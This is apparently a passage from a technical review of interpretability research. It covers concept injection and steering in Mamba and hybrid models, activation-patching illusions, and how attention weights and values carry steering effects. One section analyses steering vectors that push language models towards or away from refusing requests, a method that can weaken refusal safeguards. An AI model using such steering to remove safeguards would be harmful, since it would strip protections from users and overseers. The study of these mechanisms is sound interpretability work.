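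The sum does not show how much each store contributed. A joint score of 6 for "Seattle" could come from 3 and 3, from 6 and 0, or from 8 and −2. An engineer who saw only that score, or only the .231 for association, would not know which store to edit. The result also depends on whether the engineer scales the vectors before adding the readouts. Without scaling, the sum still outperforms the residual stream on all six types, but outperforms the state on only two.

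The split also changes as the model moves through a prompt. In one of Mamba-2's middle blocks, "Seattle" ranks first in the state from the end of "Needle" to the end of the prompt. In the residual stream, it falls outside the top 100 at every block while the model processes "its northern border", then returns to first place at the final position. In a question about the birthstone emerald, by contrast, "May" becomes readable in the residual stream near the end but never reaches the state's top 100, and the model still gives the correct month number, 5. Wang and Reid chose both prompts as illustrations, so these cases do not show how common either pattern is.

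A common set of output coordinates also doesn't imply that the stores share their content. The researchers found 16 output directions to which both of Mamba-2's lenses were especially sensitive. These directions accounted for 55% of the squared size of the residual lens and 66% of that of the state lens. A joint readout restricted to them scored only .233 on multihop questions, while removing them left a score of .643. Two stores can therefore affect the output along similar directions even when most of the readable concepts lie outside those directions.

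### Naming an injected concept

The simplest edit adds a concept that the prompt does not contain. Wang and Reid told each model that a researcher might inject a thought, asked whether it detected one, and began its reply for it by saying that it did and that the thought was about a particular word. They counted a success if the model's most likely next token was the injected word. They tested three Mamba models and Nemotron-3.5, an NVIDIA hybrid of Mamba-2 and attention layers.

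| Model | Named after injection into the residual stream | Named after injection into the state |
|---|---|---|
| Mamba-1 | 0 of 99 | 0 of 99 |
| Mamba-2 | 0 of 99 | 4 of 99 |
| Mamba-3 | 6 of 101 | 49 of 101 |
| Nemotron-3.5 | 0 of 99 | 93 of 99 |

On Mamba-3 and Nemotron, injecting into the recurrent state affected the output much more than injecting into the residual stream. In one trial, the word "lightning" ranked below 18,000th in both models without an injection and first with one. But the injection was eight times the average size of the state's normal activity, and the reply supplied to the model already stated that there was a thought to name. The experiment therefore does not test whether the models detect an injection unprompted or can report what their states normally contain.

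Mamba-2 also shows that a component can be easy to read but hard to steer. Its recurrent state scored higher than the residual stream on every recovery test, yet the model named only 4 of 99 concepts injected into that state.

### Replacing one concept with another

In the next experiments, the researchers replaced a concept already active in the model. Let x be the contents of the residual stream or the state, let a be the lens direction of the old concept and let b be that of the new one, both of length 1. Wang and Reid compared three edits:

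- A signed edit changes x to x + (x·a)(b − a). It removes the amount of x along a and adds the same amount along b.
- A guarded edit changes x to x + |x·a|(b − a), so it always pushes towards b and away from a.
- An exchange swaps the amounts of a and b that make up x.

Suppose a and b are perpendicular, and write x as a pair with the old concept's amount first. The three edits give:

| Starting amounts | Signed | Guarded | Exchange |
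|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | (0, 3) | (0, 3) | (1, 2) |
| (−2, 1) | (0, −1) | (−4, 3) | (1, −2) |

In the second row, the store starts with a negative amount of the old concept. The signed edit and the exchange then lower the new concept, which the researcher wants to raise.

The researchers made these edits at every prompt position in the middle half of the blocks and scored them on two tasks. In the naming task, the model answers a request such as "Name a country", and the edit might replace Canada with Brazil. The edit succeeds if "Brazil" enters the five most likely next tokens. In the two-hop task, the model must apply a relation to the edited concept. For example, if the edit replaces Brazil with Mexico in a question about a country's language, the correct answer is "Spanish", and "Mexico" counts as a failure.

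| Model and edit | Naming: residual, state, both | Two-hop answers out of 90: residual, state, both |
|---|---|---|
| Mamba-2, signed | 13%, 0%, 14% | 1, 1, 1 |
| Mamba-2, guarded | 87%, 77%, 99% | 12, 2, 6 |
| Mamba-2, exchange | 36%, 0%, 34% | 7, 1, 7 |
| Mamba-3, signed | 96%, 16%, 97% | 3, 12, 14 |
| Mamba-3, guarded | 98%, 91%, 93% | 0, 16, 0 |
| Mamba-3, exchange | 29%, 1%, 28% | 6, 1, 6 |
| Nemotron, signed | 95%, 1%, 94% | 31, 0, 31 |
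| Nemotron, guarded | 97%, 79%, 100% | 16, 5, 1 |
| Nemotron, exchange | 19%, 0%, 21% | 16, 0, 15 |

The percentages come from 335 trials on Mamba-2, 728 on Mamba-3 and 621 on Nemotron. Without any edit, each Mamba model gave the requested two-hop answer on 1 of the 90 trials, so Mamba-2's score of 1 under the signed edit is no improvement.

Editing Mamba-2's state can steer its output, although the signed edit failed to do so. A researcher who tried only that edit might have concluded that the state is readable but not steerable. The guarded edit to the same state put the target among the top five in 258 of 335 naming trials. Random directions of matching size never did so, and neither did the guarded edit with its direction reversed. In a separate run with a small fixed edit size, the state edit raised the target's rank in 332 of 335 trials, though it reached the top five in only 49.

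That route mainly led models to name the concept. On Mamba-2's two-hop task, the guarded state edit produced the requested answer only twice. Across the recurrent models, guarded edits to both stores often made the model output the new concept itself. When the researchers replaced Einstein with Newton in a question about a first name, all four models output "Newton" instead of "Isaac".

Mamba-3 is the clearest example of a joint edit hiding the effect of editing one component. Guarded steering gave the requested answer in 16 trials when the researchers edited the recurrent state alone, and in none when they edited both the state and the residual stream. In one trial, they replaced the concept "elephant" with "snake", and the requested answer was "tongue". The state edit produced "tongue", but the joint edit produced "snake". In 11 of the 16 trials where the state edit succeeded, the joint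 edit produced the replacement concept like this. A researcher who tried only the joint edit would have recorded no successes and had no reason to suspect that editing one component could redirect the answer.

This interference does not happen with every edit. Under the signed edit, Mamba-3 gave 12 requested answers with state steering and 14 with joint steering. Wang and Reid do not identify the cause of the interference. The edited concept may compete with its own answer for the output, but they leave this and other explanations untested.

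Nemotron's results also show that neither the residual stream nor the recurrent state works better for every intervention. Injection worked 93 times through the state and never through the residual stream, but the signed edit produced 31 two-hop answers through the residual stream and none through the state.

### Whether ablation gives the same ranking

Wang and Reid also removed readable content from the residual stream and the recurrent state separately. At each block and position they tested, they selected up to ten lens directions that best described the unedited activity, then reran the model without the part of the activity along those directions. They report this comparison only for Mamba-2. Of the 37 answers the model originally got right, 22 stayed correct after the removal from the residual stream, and all 37 stayed correct after the removal from the state.

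| Measure on Mamba-2 | Residual stream | Recurrent state |
|---|---|---|
| Multihop recovery score | .475 | .557 |
| Correct answers lost after ablation | 15 of 37 | 0 of 37 |
| Injected concepts named | 0 of 99 | 4 of 99 |
| Naming after the guarded edit | 87% | 77% |
| Two-hop answers after the guarded edit | 12 of 90 | 2 of 90 |

The residual stream ranks first under ablation and both guarded edits, while the recurrent state ranks first under recovery and injection. Even where ablation and steering give the same order, they give different sizes for the gap. Based on the ablation, the state would appear to have no influence, but editing it in the same lens coordinates changed the output in most naming trials.

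Neither ablation result measures the effect of removing a whole store. Removing ten directions leaves the rest of the state in place, possibly with other copies of the same information. Removing the entire state would cut off almost everything a pure Mamba model carries from one token to the next, and a similar removal severely damaged Falcon-H1.

The damage to the residual stream was not specific to concepts either. Removing sets of ordinary coordinates with similar variance left 22 or 26 of the 37 answers correct. One unusually large coordinate accounted for about 85% of the residual stream's squared length in the edited blocks. Removing it left none of the answers correct, which was more damage than removing ten directions chosen for the concepts they represent.

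In *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) used ablation to choose where to steer. They zeroed groups of recurrent activations and measured the loss in next-token accuracy. They then multiplied a group by 5 if removing it lowered performance by more than 2%, and by 2 if removing it made a smaller difference in either direction. Performance rose by an average of 8.27% across seven models and six benchmarks. But in the original Mamba model, the procedure selected 668 of 768 groups, so the gain is weak evidence that ablation finds the best places to steer. The method also strengthens existing signals, which is a different task from replacing one concept with another.

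### Limits of the comparison

The three edits naturally differ in size, and Wang and Reid did not match them. Each random control is the same size as the edit it accompanies, which helps show that direction matters, but not that the guarded edit works better than the signed edit at equal strength. The lengths of the residual and state vectors are not comparable either, so the naming rates of 87% and 77% on Mamba-2 do not show which store responds more to an edit of equal strength.

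The edits also differ in how long they last. A state edit carries into the next state through Aₜ, and the researchers edit that state too, so changes can build up along the prompt. An edit to the residual stream directly changes one position and reaches later tokens only through the states of later blocks. In Nemotron, the researchers also edited the residual stream at 27 blocks but only 12 states.

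The pure Mamba models are small, with 1.5 to 2.8 billion parameters, and answered only 20 to 27 of the 90 original two-hop questions correctly, so some edits may have failed because the model lacked the knowledge needed for the new answer. Nemotron is larger and answered 49 correctly, but its attention layers store information about earlier tokens in a cache that the experiments neither read nor edited. That cache could still contain an unedited copy of the old concept, or a concept missing from both readouts.

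### How an edit can activate a dormant pathway

Better-matched edits would show more reliably which store is easier to steer, but they would not by themselves show that the model normally uses the edited information. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes an activation-patching illusion, in which an edit produces the expected answer through a pathway that is normally inactive.

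Their edit copies activity along one direction from run A into run B. Let act_A and act_B be a component's activations in the two runs, and let v be a direction of length 1. The amounts along v are p_A = v·act_A and p_B = v·act_B, and the patched activation is

act_patched = act_B + (p_A − p_B)v

For this to change the output, the two runs must differ along v, and later components must respond to v. The illusion occurs when these two properties come from different directions:

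v = (v_disconnected + v_dormant)/√2

The activity along v_disconnected differs between the runs but has no effect downstream. The activity along v_dormant is the same in both runs, but changing it would change the output. The edit takes the difference along v_disconnected and adds half of it along v_dormant.

Makelov and colleagues illustrate this with a network whose output always equals its input x. Its hidden values are h₁ = x, h₂ = 0 and h₃ = x, and its output is y = 2h₂ + h₃. The first value is disconnected, the second is dormant, and the third carries the signal. Here is what happens when a researcher copies activity from a run with x = 3 into a run with x = 1:

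| Copied activity | Hidden values after the edit | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₁ | (3, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₂ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Both h₁ and h₂ | (3, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Only the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (2, 1, 1) | 3 |
| h₃ | (1, 0, 3) | 3 |

The last two edits give the same output, but only the last one uses the value that normally carries the signal. Copying one direction that combines h₁ and h₂ has the full effect, even though copying both in full has none.

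The researchers found a similar case in GPT-2 small, using sentences like the earlier one about Mary and John. They searched the layer 8 MLP for a direction that carried the order of the two names, although earlier work had found that this MLP contributes little to the task. They used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction so that copying it between runs produces a chosen output. Copying the MLP's whole activation increased the right name's lead by 8%, while copying only the learned direction reduced the lead by 46.7%.

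At least three quarters of the MLP's activation space has no effect on what the MLP writes to the residual stream. They then split the learned direction into the part inside that subspace and the part outside it. Copying only the inside part had no effect, and copying only the outside part removed 13.5% of the lead, so most of the original effect needed both parts together. By contrast, a direction learned in the residual stream after the same layer removed 140.7% of the lead, enough to reverse the average preference, and still removed 127.5% after a similar correction. Further experiments supported this direction's role in the model's normal computation.

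The description "dormant" is open to dispute. In the toy network, the contribution of h₁ and h₂ can also be divided between the directions (1, 1, 0)/√2 and (1, −1, 0)/√2. The first contributes x to the output and the second contributes −x, so they cancel, as in the contraceptive pill example, and copying only one direction breaks the balance. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge this equivalent view but doubt it as a general explanation, because their results would then imply that almost every MLP between two communicating components contains a pair of canceling directions.

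Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain why an edit to part of an activation can have a larger effect than replacing all of it. Let Δ be the difference between the two runs' activations and w the direction in which the output rises fastest. For small differences, copying along a direction d of length 1 changes the output by

e(d) = (w·d)(d·Δ)

The effects along any full set of perpendicular directions add up to w·Δ, the effect of copying the whole activation. One direction can therefore have a larger effect than the whole activation only if the other directions have a combined effect of the opposite sign. If Δ = (1, 0) and w = (0, 1), copying the whole activation has no effect, but copying along the direction halfway between them has an effect of 0.5, and copying along the remaining perpendicular direction has an effect of −0.5.

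Training that rewards ever larger effects tends to find such directions. On a movie review task in Qwen2.5-0.5B, Tanyel and Ayvaz trained a direction in the last internal state before the output. Copying only the state's component along that direction moved the answer three times as far as replacing the whole state, which at this point has exactly the same effect as replacing the entire input. Across fourteen models, most of the excess disappeared when they trained the direction to match the effect of replacing the whole input rather than to maximize its own effect, so much of a learned edit's strength can come from how it was trained.

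The Jacobian lens chooses its directions for their influence on the output, though it does not train them on the success of an edit. In the formula above, this is like choosing d to match w without checking Δ. The recovery results are some evidence against the illusion, since they show that these directions carry relevant concepts in unedited runs. But the guarded edit can still move a store further along these directions than any natural input would. Copying the whole recurrent state from a prompt about the new concept would show how much of the effect a naturally occurring state can produce.

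### When later computation uses the edited value

Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) ran a stricter test in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to follow a sequence of moves and write the state of a small system after each one. Each state includes a bit that depends on the order of the moves. They flipped this bit in the residual stream at the token that reported it, without changing the printed token, and checked whether the next state followed from the edited bit.

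In two versions of the task, the prediction matched the edited state on 80% and 91% of trials, compared with about 2% for random edits of the same rank. With the same edit but a different next move, the prediction changed accordingly. This is evidence that the model applied its usual rule to the new value, since an edit that only pushed it towards one answer would have produced that answer after either move.

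A common steering method gave different results. Shih and colleagues tested it on a translation task in Llama and a verb tense task in Qwen. They averaged the outputs of selected attention heads on prompts with correct examples, then added the resulting vector to a run with scrambled examples. For comparison, they copied the final token's activations at the chosen layer and every later one from a run with correct examples.

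| Edit to the scrambled run | Share of the reference effect, Qwen | Share of the reference effect, Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the correct activation at one layer | 1.4% | −1.5% |
| Add the steering vector at the size of the natural difference | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Add the steering vector at full strength | 54% | 82% |

At full strength, the steering vector was 77 times as long as the typical natural difference in Qwen and 26 times in Llama. Steering worked, but not by recreating the activation that the model produces at that layer when it sees correct examples. Other structured vectors of the same length worked at least as well in Qwen, but not in Llama. The test covers one layer and one task per model, chosen because steering was effective there, so it does not rule out a natural signal spread over several layers.

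A successful edit therefore shows that, at the strength used, the later parts of the model can turn that change into the new output. If the effect of the same edit also changes with the next operation, as it did with the moves, later computation can use the edited value as an input. Showing that the model normally relies on that value requires further evidence from unedited runs and from changes of natural size.

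For the Mamba models, the two-hop task comes closest to the test with the moves, because the model must apply a relation to the edited concept to give the requested answer. Mamba-3's 16 successes suggest that later computation can sometimes use a concept written into the state. The 662 successes in naming the concept are weaker evidence of this, since a direct push towards its name could produce them. In Mamba-2, guarded edits to the state could usually bring a new concept into the top five, but all 37 correct answers stayed correct after the state's most readable directions were removed. The model therefore did not need those directions for these answers, although they can influence the output.

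## Attention weights and values behind one output

A single attention head also combines attention weights and values, which a researcher can edit separately. For each token, the head assigns attention weights to that token and the ones before it. These weights are positive and add up to 1. The head computes a vector for each token, called its value, and outputs the average of these values, weighted by attention. The output can therefore change because the head attends to different tokens or because the values have changed.

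Suppose two tokens have values 2 and 6, and the head weights them equally, so its output is 4. Changing the attention weights to 0.25 and 0.75 raises the output to 5, and so does adding 1 to both values. The two edits look the same until the values come in the opposite order:

| Edit | Output with values 2 and 6 | Output with values 6 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| Attention weights of 0.25 and 0.75 | 5 | 3 |
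| Add 1 to both values | 5 | 5 |

Adding 1 to every value raises the output by 1 on any input, whereas shifting attention weight towards a token moves the output towards that token's value.

A head computes its attention weights by comparing a query vector q, from the token it is processing, with a key vector kᵢ from each token it can read. The score for token i is q·kᵢ/√d, where d is the number of entries in each vector, and the softmax function turns the scores into attention weights. Torop, Masoomi and colleagues (2025), in *DISCO*, derive what happens when a researcher adds one fixed vector to the queries, keys or values of every token:

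- Adding v to the values adds exactly v to the head's output, because the attention weights sum to 1.
- Adding u to the queries multiplies the ratio of token i's attention weight to token j's by exp(u·(kᵢ − kⱼ)/√d), so attention moves towards tokens whose keys point along u.
- Adding w to the keys raises every score by the same amount, q·w/√d. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so the output does not change.

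In the example, the query edit must triple the ratio between the two attention weights, so u·(k₂ − k₁)/√d must equal ln 3, or about 1.1. Adding the same vector to every key has no effect, but this null result is also misleading, because changing one token's key can move attention towards that token. The derivation leaves out the rotary encoding that many models use to mark token positions, but the cancellation still holds in those models if the researcher adds w after the encoding.

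Ordinary steering adds a vector to the residual stream. An attention head computes its queries, keys and values from that stream, so the added vector changes the attention weights and the values together. Torop and colleagues instead steered queries and values directly, which lets a researcher choose the strength of each edit. Steering them directly gave the best results in 13 of 16 experiments on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B.

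A simple classifier detected concepts such as power-seeking with high accuracy in a larger share of the query and value spaces than of the heads' outputs. This may be because averaging over many tokens blurs a concept that is clear in one token's value.

### What refusal steering changes

In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) measured how much of a steering vector's effect depends on attention weights and how much on values. The vector moves a model between refusing a request and answering it. They added it to the residual stream of three language models, at every token in one layer, then blocked one part of its effect at a time.

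To freeze the attention weights, the researchers ran the model twice for each new token, first without steering and then with it. They recorded the attention weights in the first run and used them in every layer of the second. They froze the values in the same way. In two further tests, they blocked only the steering vector's direct effect, by subtracting the vector from the input to the heads' value calculations in one test and from the input to the MLPs in the other.

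The table shows how much of the steering effect each edit removed. In each pair, the first figure is for steering towards refusal and the second is for steering away from it. Each figure comes from 100 prompts.

| Blocked effect | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen 3 8B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On attention weights | 3%, 6% | 11%, 15% | 5%, 13% | 8.83% |
| On values | 57%, 74% | 96%, 60% | 47%, 50% | 64% |
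| On values, direct only | 35%, 60% | 86%, 38% | 17%, 46% | 47% |
| On MLPs, direct only | 29%, 23% | 50%, 76% | 60%, 33% | 45.17% |

Steering worked almost as well when the heads kept reading from the same tokens, but much less well when their values could not change. The percentages are not shares of one total, because freezing the values also blocks changes that reach them through earlier MLPs. Each response is scored only as a refusal or not, so the percentages, like accuracy, can miss smaller effects.

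The form of the edit helps explain why the attention weights mattered so little. The researchers added the same vector s at every token, so its direct contribution to a head's output has the same direction whichever tokens the head attends to. Cheng and colleagues call this contribution the steering value vector:

svv = (s ⊙ γ)W_V W_O

Here γ contains the scaling weights of the layer's normalisation, ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and W_V and W_O are the head's value and output matrices. The normalisation also divides by a number that varies between tokens, so the attention weights can still affect the contribution's length but not its direction.

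Because the formula contains only the steering vector and trained weights, the researchers could calculate each head's contribution without a prompt. They then found the vocabulary tokens that each contribution promoted most. For one head in Gemma's layer 16, these included "prohibition" and "forbidding".

Another head, head 6 in Gemma's layer 17, worked against the steering. It had a strongly negative importance score, and its top tokens made no sense until the researchers reversed the sign of its vector, which revealed words related to harm. The head was therefore removing a concept that other heads were adding. As in the contraceptive pill example, the total effect did not show this opposition.

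Cheng and colleagues suggest this could happen because the model represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so a vector that expresses a concept well in some heads expresses its opposite in others. They did not test this explanation. They also hand-picked the words they display from each head's top 20.

### Different steering vectors, one circuit

Cheng and colleagues compared three ways of making a refusal vector in Gemma and Llama. The first took the difference between average internal states on two sets of prompts. The second trained a vector to make the wanted responses more probable, and the third trained one to favour wanted responses over unwanted ones. All three vectors steered the models effectively, but their directions differed considerably, with cosine similarities of 0.10 to 0.42. Their similar results could have come from different mechanisms or from a shared one.

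The researchers scored every connection between components after the steering layer. The score estimates how much the connection contributes to the logit difference between the next token the steered model would choose and the one the unsteered model would choose. They multiplied the change steering makes in the sending component's output by the sensitivity of the logit difference to the receiving component's input. They averaged this sensitivity over ten steering strengths.

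They then kept only the highest-scoring connections, called a circuit, and held all others at their unsteered values. The circuit's faithfulness is the share of the steering effect that survives:

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m is the logit difference when steering acts through the circuit C, through the whole model M, or through nothing (∅). In Gemma, 900 of the 8,790 connections were enough to reach a faithfulness of 0.85 with the averaged vector. The connections outside the circuit had a faithfulness close to zero.

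When the researchers compared a smaller circuit for one vector with a larger circuit for another, about 90% or more of the smaller circuit's connections were also in the larger one. The larger circuits contained at most about 15% of all connections, so the expected overlap by chance was no more than that.

Circuits can overlap heavily and still work differently, so the researchers also steered with one vector while letting it act only through the circuit they had found for another. Most of the effect remained in every combination. Random circuits twice as large had a faithfulness below 0.1.

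The swap provides stronger evidence of equivalence than similar refusal rates do, because it intervenes inside the model. That evidence covers the circuits' role as routes for these vectors, but not everything that passes through them. For example, one head in Gemma's layer 25 promoted harm-related words under two of the vectors but not under the one trained to make wanted responses more probable.

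The three vectors were not fully independent, because the researchers used the averaged vector to generate some of the training responses for the other two. They also did not test a vector for an unrelated concept. The shared circuit may therefore carry the effects of many kinds of strong edits at that layer, rather than being specific to refusal.

### Attention compared with feed-forward layers

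On average, blocking the refusal vector's direct effect on the values did slightly more damage to steering than blocking its direct effect on the MLPs, the feed-forward part of each layer (47% versus 45.17%), but the models differed widely. Blocking the values did more damage in Gemma, while blocking the MLPs did more in Qwen if the two steering directions count equally. In Llama, blocking the values did more damage when steering towards refusal, and blocking the MLPs did more when steering away from it.

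Counting connections also gives a different ranking from comparing their strengths. In Llama's circuit for the averaged vector, 35% of the connections led to queries and 20% to MLPs. Among the 1,000 strongest, 6% led to queries and 53% to MLPs. Each layer has many heads but only one MLP, so there are far more possible connections to queries. Counting every connection in the circuit equally would overstate the importance of the queries.

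Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, found a similar pattern in vectors they had trained to improve mathematical reasoning. They used reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct answers, and changed only the vector. To see which components processed it, they studied a vector added just before the final layer. If X is the input to that layer and we leave out normalisation, the layer computes

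Y = X + attention(X)

Z = Y + MLP(Y)

Adding the vector to X lets both the attention heads and the MLP process it. Adding it to Y skips attention, and adding it to Z skips both. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, skipping attention kept more than half of the gain in accuracy. The researchers then also added the vector to the input of one head's query, key or value calculation at a time. Adding it to the value input of one particular head recovered the rest of the gain, while adding it to any single query or key input had little effect. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, skipping attention kept about 70% of the gain, but no single head accounted for the rest.

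They also trained a new vector directly at Y, where the final layer's attention cannot process it. In both models it matched the original vector's accuracy, even though the original got part of its gain through attention. Blocking a route therefore shows how much one edit depends on it, but does not rule out another edit that works without it.

Two interventions can also improve accuracy similarly through different mechanisms. In Qwen, a vector added after the final layer mostly made the model more likely to begin its answer with "To". Adding "To" to the end of each prompt raised the unsteered model's accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's gain.

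Sinii and colleagues found that vectors at many different layers gave similar gains too. But by the time the change from an early vector reached a later layer, it was nearly perpendicular to the vector they had trained for that layer. Cheng and colleagues found interchangeable circuits for vectors at the same layer, but these results are a reason not to assume the same across layers.

### When attention weights carry the effect

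A looped transformer passes its internal state through the same layers several times before it answers. In *Shared Weights, Selected Computations*, Wu, Hu and Zhang (2026) studied Ouro-2.6B, a looped language model. The model read ten shuffled sentences such as "Alice passes the letter to Bob" and had to name the person holding the letter after a given number of steps.

The researchers trained Ouro on questions with one to four steps, froze it, and then trained a steering map on questions with one to eight steps. The map changes each token's state h to hW + b before the second, third and fourth loops. Ouro answered 251 of 256 eight-step questions correctly with the map and none without it.

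To separate where the heads read from what they read there, Wu and colleagues built pairs of prompts. For example, suppose the same seven transfers take the letter from Alice to Carol in both prompts. Carol then passes it to David in prompt 1 but to Emma in prompt 2. The question in prompt 1 starts from Alice, so the answer is David. The question in prompt 2 starts from someone else, and the answer is Bob.

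They selected sixteen heads in the last loop and copied their attention weights, values or complete outputs from the run on prompt 1 into the run on prompt 2. The steering map was active in both runs. With attention weights from prompt 1 and values from prompt 2, the heads should read Carol's transfer in prompt 2 and the answer should be Emma. Copying the complete outputs should give David. The table shows the answers for 256 such pairs, using the names from the example:

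| Copied from prompt 1 | Bob | David | Emma | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 252 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Attention weights | 37 | 0 | 182 | 37 |
| Values | 221 | 0 | 24 | 11 |
| Complete outputs | 5 | 240 | 7 | 4 |

The attention weights therefore mostly determined which transfer the heads read, while the content still came from prompt 2. Next, the researchers copied activity between steered and unsteered runs on the same eight-step questions:

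| Run | Correct answers out of 256 |
|---|---|
| Unsteered | 0 |
| Steered | 251 |
| Unsteered, with steered attention weights | 248 |
| Unsteered, with steered values | 0 |
| Steered, with unsteered attention weights | 0 |

Copying attention weights from an unrelated puzzle, from the second loop, or from sixteen other heads in the same layers also produced no correct answers. Wu and colleagues do not claim that copying the attention weights is equivalent to steering. Steering succeeded on four questions where copying them failed, and the reverse happened on one.

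The result for values covers only the sixteen heads, which the researchers had chosen by testing the effect of copying attention weights, so other heads' values could still matter. The attention weights in the last loop also depend on everything the steering changed in earlier loops. They might point to the right transfer because values and MLPs in those loops had already helped compute who held the letter.

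The effect was weaker in three small looped models that followed links between ten nodes in a graph. The unsteered models chose the next node correctly 39.2% of the time, and steering raised this to 99.7%. Copying steered attention weights into the unsteered run raised accuracy to 61.6%, which recovered about 37% of the gain from steering. Copying unsteered attention weights into the steered run lowered accuracy to 68.1%. Both tests copied only the second layer's attention weights at the answer position.

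Copying the attention weights at every position in that layer had a larger effect. The researchers steered one run to move one node ahead and another to move two. Copying the weights from the two-node run into the one-node run raised the share of two-node answers from 0.1% to 65.9%. Copying in the other direction raised the share of one-node answers from 0.5% to 78.5%. Wu and colleagues had selected these three models because their predictions sometimes advanced one node per loop and sometimes two, so the averages may not hold for other models trained in the same way.

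### Why the results do not conflict

Both papers include a test that replaces the attention weights in a steered run with unsteered ones. The replacement removed 8.83% of the effect of refusal steering and all of the effect in Ouro.

The refusal and letter tasks need different changes. The change that favours refusal can be much the same on every prompt, and adding one vector to all the values supplies it wherever the heads attend. In the letter task, the right name is already in the prompt but differs between prompts. One fixed vector cannot favour Carol's recipient on every prompt, just as adding 1 to both values in the opening example cannot favour a particular token. Changing the attention weights can favour the right name, because the output then depends on what the chosen token contains. An MLP cannot copy the name from another token, since it processes each token separately.

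The edits also differ in how they affect the keys. The refusal vector is the same at every token, so any fixed amount it adds to the keys cancels in the softmax, while Ouro's steering map depends on each token's state, so it can change some keys more than others and move attention between tokens.

The papers also tested different claims. Cheng and colleagues found that refusal steering relies heavily on values. They did not copy steered values into an unsteered run, so their results don't show whether those values alone would produce the effect.

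Copying attention weights from one run into another combines them with the other run's values. Neither run produces this combination on its own, so the activation-patching illusion could arise here too. The "Emma" answers are some evidence against this, because with the copied attention weights, the model gave the name listed in prompt 2 for the selected transfer.

### Models with the same answer but different responses to steering

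Wu and colleagues also compared whole models trained to give the same answer. They trained five pairs of small looped models to name the node eight links ahead after eight loops. The models in each pair started with identical weights and saw the same examples. One received feedback only on its final answer, while the other also received feedback on the correct node after each earlier loop.

The researchers then froze the models, ran one extra loop, and trained steering maps to move the answer one or two nodes further:

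| Feedback during training | Extra loop without steering | Steered one node ahead | Steered two nodes ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | Stays at the answer | 66.5% correct | 50.5% correct |
| Every loop | Moves one node ahead | 100% correct | 13.2% correct |

The models trained only on the final answer were easier to steer two nodes ahead in all five pairs, and the others were easier to steer one node ahead. Comparing their answers after eight loops would not have revealed this difference. Wu and colleagues take it as evidence that the map selects computations the model has already learned rather than creating new ones. But they tested only one kind of map, and a more flexible edit might reach targets that this one could not.

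## How to test whether two components are equivalent

The looped models in each pair gave the same answer after eight loops but behaved differently in a ninth. They therefore count as equivalent only if the comparison stops after the eighth loop. Researchers comparing two components inside one model also have to choose what the comparison includes.

### The definition

Components A and B are functionally equivalent, for a set of interventions, a set of inputs, a set of readouts and a tolerance ε, if

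|r(x, e on A) − r(x, e on B)| ≤ ε

for every intervention e, input x and readout r in those sets. The term r(x, e on A) is the value of readout r when a researcher runs the model on input x and applies intervention e to A. An intervention might be "set the output to zero" or "swap in the output from another prompt".

Suppose a network computes y = max(a, min(b, 1)), where a and b are the signals from components A and B, and both normally equal 1. The output is the larger of the two signals, with b capped at 1. If researchers can only set one signal to zero, A and B are equivalent, because y stays at 1 whichever signal they choose. If they can also set a signal to 3, A and B are no longer equivalent, because y rises to 3 when they edit A but stays at 1 when they edit B.

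Testing more inputs or readouts can reveal a difference between two components. Components that output x and x² agree on the inputs 0 and 1 but not on 2. Two heads that add the same amount to the logit of "Paris" may add different amounts to the logit of "Rome". Equivalent components must match for every combination of intervention, input and readout in the chosen sets, so an equivalence over wide sets also holds over any narrower sets within them, but the reverse may not be true.

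Without further assumptions, no finite number of tests can establish that two components are equivalent on infinitely many inputs. Suppose A outputs f(x) and B outputs f(x) + k(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3). A researcher who compares them at x = 1, 2 and 3 will find that they agree every time, but at x = 4 they differ by 6k, and k can be any number. Testing more inputs would just add more factors to the product. The same argument applies to testing a finite number of edit sizes.

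A finite set of tests can show that two components are equivalent if it covers every possible input. If it doesn't, the tests can still bound the difference between the components' outputs, provided the researcher knows the maximum rate at which that difference can change. If it changes by at most L per unit of input x, and tests spaced h apart all find no difference, the outputs differ by at most Lh/2 between those points. For a large language model, this bound may be too loose to be useful.

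The tolerance also means that two components can each be equivalent to a third without being equivalent to each other. If A is within 0.03 of B, and B is within 0.03 of C, A and C can still differ by as much as 0.06.

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) applies a related definition to explanations of whole models. It treats two interpretations as equivalent if the networks that implement them are equivalent. It finds these networks by changing components that do not affect the behaviour, then compares the networks' internal representations.

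### When finding no difference is informative

Researchers usually compare average effects over a sample of inputs, so the comparison has sampling error. Suppose a researcher ablates A and then B on the same 100 prompts. The two effects differ by 0.02 logits on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8 across prompts. The standard error is 0.8/√100 = 0.08, and the 95% confidence interval for the true average difference runs from about −0.14 to 0.18. An ordinary significance test would not detect a difference, but the true difference could still be 0.15 logits.

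*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), a study of language models used as graders, reports a minimum detectable effect beside each null result. This is the smallest difference that a test would detect 80% of the time, and it equals 2.8 times the standard error. In the example it is 0.22. If removing A lowers the readout by 0.15 and removing B doesn't change it, the experiment would miss the difference slightly more than half the time.

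An equivalence test instead asks whether the data rule out a difference large enough to matter. The usual procedure, called two one-sided tests, has four steps:

1. Before running the experiment, choose a margin m, so that any difference smaller than m counts as unimportant.
2. Test whether the true difference is greater than −m.
3. Test whether it is less than m.
4. Declare equivalence only if both tests succeed at the 5% level.

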